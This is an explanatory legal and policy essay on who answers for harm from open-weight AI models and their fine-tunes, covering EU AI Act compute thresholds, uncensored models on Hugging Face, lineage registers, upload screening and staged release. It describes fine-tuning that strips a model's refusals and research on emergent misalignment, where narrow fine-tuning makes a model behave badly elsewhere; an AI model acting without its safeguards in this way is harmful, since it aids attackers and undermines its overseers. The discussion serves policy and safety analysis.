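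The most common objection is that an image model is a general tool, like a camera or Photoshop, and its maker shouldn't answer for every crime committed with it. That is a good reason not to hold A liable just because its model can produce a sexual picture of V, but it is a weaker reply to a design claim, which depends on whether A could have removed one dangerous ability without unreasonable expense or loss of usefulness. A model trained without pornography can still draw landscapes, products and clothed people, though it may be worse at anatomy and useless for lawful adult art.

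Developers also object that A may face claims for years over copies that strangers have altered and that A can't correct. It would be unfair to judge a 2022 release by what researchers discovered in 2023. But a developer that knows it can't recall a model has more reason to test it carefully before publishing the weights.

The objection that liability could harm open research is the hardest to answer. Stable Diffusion grew out of work by a university group in Munich, and few universities could pay a class-action judgment of $150 million or insure against one. If universities stopped publishing weights, large companies with closed models would face less competition, and outside researchers would have fewer models to examine for safety problems.

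The EU exempts non-commercial developers from its no-fault directive for similar reasons, so V would have to prove that such a developer was at fault under national law. A legislature could instead protect any developer that filtered its training data, tested the model before release and published the results. That would give A a clear standard and a reason to meet it, but V could not recover damages from A if A met the standard and D made the pictures anyway.

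## What does this mean for fine-tunes of frontier open-weight models?

Someone who fine-tunes one of the most capable open-weight models almost never takes on the EU duties of that model's provider, even if the fine-tune removes every safeguard. Those duties stay with the original developer. Most of the laws on sexual images don't apply either when a model writes text, because they require a picture and usually an identifiable person in it.

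### When does B become the provider?

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications used to train it, is more than 10²³ and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Early image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 may fall below this threshold, but frontier language models are far above it.

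B becomes the provider of a modified model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If B can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most advanced models.

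The LoRA from the earlier example, which B trained in 15 minutes on a home computer, comes nowhere near either threshold. A good consumer graphics card performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the training used

900 seconds × 10¹⁴ = 9 × 10¹⁶, or roughly 10¹⁷ operations.

The lower threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, some 370,000 times as much. B would have to run the card for more than ten years to reach it, and for more than a thousand years to reach the threshold for a model with systemic risk. Even if B rented eight data-centre chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would complete about 2 × 10²¹ operations in a week, a seventeenth of the lower threshold.

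Almost no fine-tune on a hub therefore makes its author a provider. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify, but expects the number to grow as companies spend more compute on them. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal and management study by Hacker and Holweg, cites an estimate that the later stages of training may have taken 40% of the compute for OpenAI's o1 model. A well-funded company that used as much compute to modify someone else's model would become a provider.

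B must also supply the model in the course of a commercial activity, the same condition that keeps many hobbyists outside the EU's ban on nudification tools. When one party develops a model and uploads it to a repository that another party hosts, the Commission treats the uploader as the provider, so C doesn't become the provider in B's place.

Even if B became a provider, the resulting duties would do little for V. For an ordinary general-purpose model, B would have to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. B could do all of this and still offer a model for making sexual pictures of V.

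The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission has said it will revise them as technology and the market change. Anyone relying on the one-third figure should check that the current version still includes it.

### Does compute track harm?

The European Commission chose compute partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily. A model's training compute is roughly proportional to its size times the amount of training data. A relative threshold therefore applies the same standard to people who modify small models and those who modify large ones. It also gives thousands of small developers a clear answer. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold as a way to let the vast majority of them build on existing models without excessive regulation.

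The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it is a worse proxy for how much harm a modification can cause. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. They also describe an organisation that fine-tunes an advanced model on hate speech from an internet forum. Yannic Kilcher did much the same to a far weaker model in 2022 to create GPT-4chan.

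A model's compute figure can also understate the abilities it has inherited. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Under the guidelines, the developer doesn't have to count the compute that produced the large model, so the small one can gain many of its abilities and still have a low official figure. Merging raises the opposite problem, because combining two models takes very little work, but developers must include the compute that went into both when they estimate whether the result has systemic risk. It is unclear whether someone who merges another large model into A's must also count the other model's compute towards the one-third threshold.

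Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured check of who might suffer from a modification and how. B would become a provider if B crossed the threshold or the scan revealed a major new risk. Under their test, changing a model's weights to remove its refusals would typically be a substantial modification, however little compute it took. The scan would probably also reveal a major new risk in a LoRA called "V undressed", because of its obvious effect on V's rights.

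This test would follow harm more closely, but it would be harder to apply. Two careful people could scan the same model and disagree, and B has an incentive to find no risk. Its legal basis is also weak. Hacker and Holweg argue by analogy from Article 25 of the AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems, and from a recital on fine-tuning. A court would be reluctant to uphold a fine based on an analogy, particularly when B had followed the Commission's guidelines.

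The guidelines leave some room for a stricter approach. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only "indicative" of that. If a company removed the safeguards from a frontier model and sold the result, the Commission could argue that this significantly changed the systemic risk. However, the company would defend itself by citing the Commission's own FAQ, which describes the one-third threshold as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

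### What must A do before releasing the weights?

A provider of a general-purpose model normally has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, but not from the duties on copyright and training data. To qualify, A must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and A can't charge for this. The non-commercial licence for FLUX.1 dev would not qualify, nor would one that charges only larger businesses. But under the guidelines, A can ban uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental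 rights if the restrictions are proportionate, so a clause against making sexual images of real people shouldn't disqualify the model.

A loses the exemption if the model has systemic risk. The AI Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer. A must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though this protection has limited value once A has published the weights.

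A can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. In its safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out four risks that developers of these models must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- serious cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
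- loss of human control over the model.

An appendix also lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the other risks to consider. Image abuse is therefore relevant to a frontier developer, but it is a lower priority than weapons or hacking.

For open-weight models, the most important part of the Code concerns attempts to defeat safeguards. A's safeguards should be robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how A plans to release the model. If anyone can download the model, a refusal that B can easily train away is weak protection, even if it works well on A's own servers.

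Signatories also need independent evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this comparison considers benchmark results and features such as architecture. It would need care with derivatives, because a fine-tune that no longer refuses harmful requests can have the same architecture as the original and score similarly on ordinary capability tests.

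According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine A up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require A to recall a model from the market, but A cannot delete copies from other people's computers.

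A developer can avoid being the model's provider by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution and use. If a business then builds the model into a system and offers it in the EU, that business becomes the model's provider. The authorities can then regulate the business, but this does not address private users in the EU who download the weights anyway.

### How capable are the models people can download?

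Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. A hacking skill that first appears in a closed model could soon be available in one that people can run at home, where no developer can monitor for misuse. The gap may differ for any particular dangerous skill.

People already publish many open language models with the safeguards removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Others had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Merged models and some data sets brought the total to 12,360 repositories. About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

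An AI model classified the repositories, and the researchers did not check its accuracy against human judgement, so the totals are approximate. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, and reported that the site had flagged only 16.5% of those 11,598. The two studies used different search methods and covered different periods, so comparing their totals doesn't show how fast the number grew.

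The totals also don't show how many *frontier* models people have altered. About 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs data were models with between 3 and 8 billion weights, which are small enough to run on many laptops and far less capable than the leading open models. Removing refusals from a small model may make its conversation ruder but add little danger. It matters more when the underlying model could give expert help with an attack.

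### How does a dangerous language model differ from a LoRA of V?

Suppose A now releases a frontier language model, and B fine-tunes it until it stops refusing dangerous requests or becomes better at a harmful skill. B then uploads the result to C.

| | A LoRA that sexualises V | A language model without refusals, or with a dangerous skill |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | V, who can complain and sue | Usually nobody until someone uses the model to cause harm |
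| Unlawful output | A sexual picture of V is often illegal to publish and sometimes illegal to make | The text is usually legal, though acting on it may be a crime |
| Visible purpose | Often clear from the title, samples or training pictures | Often unclear, because people also want such models for lawful work |
| Scale of harm | Severe for V, and similar abuse is already common | Usually small, but potentially very large |
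| Reversibility | Quick removal can prevent further pictures but can't undo the harm to V | Removal does little once copies spread, and nobody can undo a successful attack |

The lack of a victim matters most for enforcement. Much of the law on intimate images relies on V to find the file, report it and explain why it is unlawful. No individual can send C a notice on behalf of everyone a hacker might attack in the future. A regulator or outside researcher would have to do this instead, usually before any harm had occurred.

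Purpose is also harder to establish. A security company may want a model that answers questions about attacks to help defend its clients, and a novelist may want one that will write about murder. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards, and its AI classifier labeled 25% of them explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous. The evidence against B would be stronger if B trained the model on stolen passwords or advertised it to criminals, but removing refusals does not by itself show what B wants people to do with the model.

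US, EU and UK hosting rules apply to language models much as they do to LoRAs. But a model without refusals often isn't illegal, in which case a complaint wouldn't require C to remove it, even in the EU and the UK. C can still enforce its own terms, as Hugging Face did when it removed a model advertised for "offensive cyber".

Tool offences also exist for hacking, and legislators created them long before the recent laws on image generators. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply a program or data intending people to use it for hacking, or believing that they are likely to. This could cover a model fine-tuned for break-ins. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to have a similar offence for programs designed or adapted primarily for attacks on computer systems. B would be at risk under these laws for selling the model on a criminal forum, but much less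 so for only making a general model more willing to answer questions.

Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. A prosecutor would have to show that B had this intent and that publishing a model counts as distributing the information it can produce. B could raise the same First Amendment arguments as the author of a LoRA.

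The EU's new product liability rules may suit these cases better than they suit image abuse, because they cover death and physical injury. But victims would still have to link their injuries to a particular model.

The British offences on image generators, the 48-hour removal rules and the EU's nudification ban don't carry over to fine-tunes of frontier models, because they all concern particular kinds of sexual material. Data protection law helps V because a LoRA of her contains information about her, but it wouldn't normally help people who might become victims of a future attack.

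By contrast, the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk have little to do with a private person's LoRA. They were written for risks such as weapons and loss of control, which were among the Commission's examples, according to ASIS International. These duties rarely pass to B, so they depend on A's decisions before release. Hacker and Holweg defend placing duties on the original developer on economic grounds, because one company at the source can often prevent harm more cheaply than a thousand businesses that build on its model. That argument is strongest for dangerous abilities that A's model already has, and weaker for those that B adds later with data A has never seen.

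### Shared testing by A and B

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", in which everyone who helps build a model does part of the safety work. The original developer would test the model and keep a copy. The developer who fine-tunes it would run the same tests on the modified version, and comparing the results would show the effect of the changes. If only the fine-tuned version produced harmful answers, the developer who fine-tuned it would generally be responsible for them. If both versions did, the original developer could be responsible too.

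The original developer would pay to test the original model, and each modifier would pay to test its own version. Modifiers who made substantial changes would assess the risks before release. For minor changes, a short internal analysis and some documentation would be enough. Smaller firms could use templates, though they would still be liable for harm.

The case for this scheme rests mainly on legal reasoning and the finding that small fine-tunes can change a model unexpectedly. Hacker and Holweg do not report a trial of it. It would probably work best for honest mistakes. In one of their examples, a company adapts a model to assess customers for car insurance, and the adapted model discriminates against some of them. Testing the model before and after the adaptation would show whether the bias came from the original model or from the company's data.

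The test works less well when B removes safeguards on purpose, because B already knows what it would show and does not want to publish the result. It could also understate A's responsibility. Suppose A's model refuses to help with an attack and B's version agrees. The test would attribute the harmful answer to B, although the knowledge behind it came from A's training and B only removed the refusal. Hacker and Holweg recognise that a developer can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alterations. To apply that principle, a court would need to know how easily A's safeguards can be removed as well as how the original model behaves.

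Open-source developers could object that hobbyists can't run professional tests. In the 10a Labs data, 61% of the people who published models with safeguards removed had published only one. Lighter requirements partly address this objection, but an anonymous uploader may ignore even a one-page template. A more realistic rule would require testing from businesses and from people who publish modified versions of models with systemic risk.

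### Records of where a model came from

A lineage record lists the models a derivative was built from. Hugging Face already lets uploaders name a base model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on the site, used this kind of information to trace links between "parent" and "child" models. If A discovered a serious flaw in its model, C could use a complete record to find the derivatives that might share the flaw.

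Information about which model a fine-tune came from is incomplete. 10a Labs couldn't identify the original model for 6.3% of its entries, mostly because people had renamed copies and left out their origin. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, relied on four recruits to collect details that weren't available automatically or in model descriptions, including whether a model came from another one. It also found that 7% of downloads went to models modified at least twice, so recording only the immediate parent would sometimes miss the original.

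Hacker and Holweg suggest two voluntary registers, one holding copies of original models and the other describing modified ones. Storage is feasible because even large models take up no more than a few terabytes. To encourage developers to take part, a new law could presume that the original model was at fault if its developer had not registered a copy. The developer could rebut this presumption by giving evidence confidentially to a neutral expert. For open-weight developers, registration would take little extra work, since they publish the files anyway. It would also preserve versions that later disappear from public sites, as Runway's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did from Hugging Face.

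Hubs and the operators of the registers would bear most of the burden, and uploaders would have to fill in another form. The obvious objection is that only honest people will complete it. But C could check some claims itself, because fine-tuning often leaves most of a model nearly unchanged. If B merges a LoRA into A's model, subtracting A's weights from the result leaves the LoRA's corrections, which have the simple pattern described in the first section. Compression blurs this pattern but doesn't necessarily hide it.

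Independent developers may also worry that a register would become a list of people to sue. To avoid this, the register could record files and account names without publishing anyone's legal identity. People can use lineage to find related models, but not to determine which ones are dangerous.

### Screening high-risk uploads

Hacker and Holweg also want AI hosts to have duties like those in the Digital Services Act, including some moderation, public reports and a way for people to flag harmful models. A stricter version would require C to check certain uploads before they go online.

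C would pay for the checks, and uploaders would have to wait for them. Checking everything would be a large task, since *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. The 12,360 that 10a Labs identified at about the same time amount to fewer than one in 200 of that total.

A search for suspicious words would be easy to run but inaccurate. 10a Labs found 17,727 repositories, mainly by searching for keywords and the accounts of known producers. Its AI classifier then rejected 30% of them as false matches. If C had blocked everything in the initial search, it would have removed more than 5,000 false matches. It would also have missed models whose producers avoided the usual words.

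Reviewing accounts may work better. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, so C could affect much of the supply by reviewing a few uploaders. This would make the models harder to find but might not make them unavailable. One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, and 10a Labs reports that copies of that account's models survive elsewhere. Models of real people that Civitai deleted spread in a similar way.

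Researchers have a strong reason to oppose deletion, because they need models without refusals to measure what an attacker could do and to test whether new safeguards work. Small developers may also distrust a company that can block their work without explaining why. C could meet much of these objections by screening only derivatives of the most capable models and asking people to register before downloading the riskiest ones. It should also give reasons for its decisions and let uploaders appeal. Registration would deter some casual misuse, though a determined person could give a false name or get a copy from someone else.

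### Testing what fine-tuning can do before release

A can also try to misuse its own model in a secure setting before publishing it. A's staff would remove the safeguards, train the model on material that might make it more dangerous, and measure the result. A would then learn what a capable attacker might achieve with the weights, not just how well the model behaves before anyone changes it.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version did not reach the level it classified as "High" risk. This shows that a large company can do such testing before a release, but the model may still reach that level later if people find better training methods or connect it to more powerful tools.

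The developer pays for this testing, which requires computing time and experts in subjects such as biology. A university may struggle to afford it, but a duty limited to models with systemic risk would mostly affect organisations that had already paid for more than 10²⁵ training operations. A test that used 1% as much compute would add modestly to that bill. Governments could fund testing for academic groups that release models near the threshold.

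Open-weight developers also argue that regulators should consider only the *additional* risk of a release, since publishing a model may change little if people can already download an equally dangerous one. This argument is reasonable for a model that offers nothing new, but less persuasive if every developer uses the previous release to justify a slightly more capable one. The total risk can then grow a great deal without any single release seeming important.

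The same approach could help with image models. A could check whether a short fine-tune makes its model produce realistic nudity, using adult performers who have consented or people who don't exist. Tests for child sexual abuse material are harder to run lawfully. In the UK, anyone running them would need the authorised-testing defence, which depends on further regulations.

### Releasing a model in stages

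With staged access, a developer first runs the model on its own servers or gives the weights to selected researchers, then publishes the weights later if no serious problems emerge. The Code of Practice includes staged access among the safeguards a developer might use.

The main drawback is that people outside the first group have to wait. Small companies may lose business to rivals with early access, and independent researchers may find it harder to check A's safety claims. A may also lose users to a competitor that publishes immediately. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, a long delay by one developer could achieve little unless others also delayed.

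Weights shared with a limited group can also leak. In early 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. If A keeps the model on its own servers, it avoids this risk, but researchers can't examine or alter the model as freely.

EU law already allows some control over access. Under the guidelines, a developer can verify users and keep the open-source exemption, as long as it doesn't unfairly discriminate between them. It would lose the exemption if it banned users from sharing the weights, and a staged release would normally need such a ban. This matters only for smaller models, because the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

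Critics in the open-source community also fear that a temporary restriction will become permanent and leave a few large companies in control of the best models. It would help to set a fixed deadline, have an independent body choose the early users, and require A to justify any extension. The delay would be most useful in cybersecurity, where software companies could use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had it. A delay of a few months would help much less against biological misuse, because developing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes far longer.
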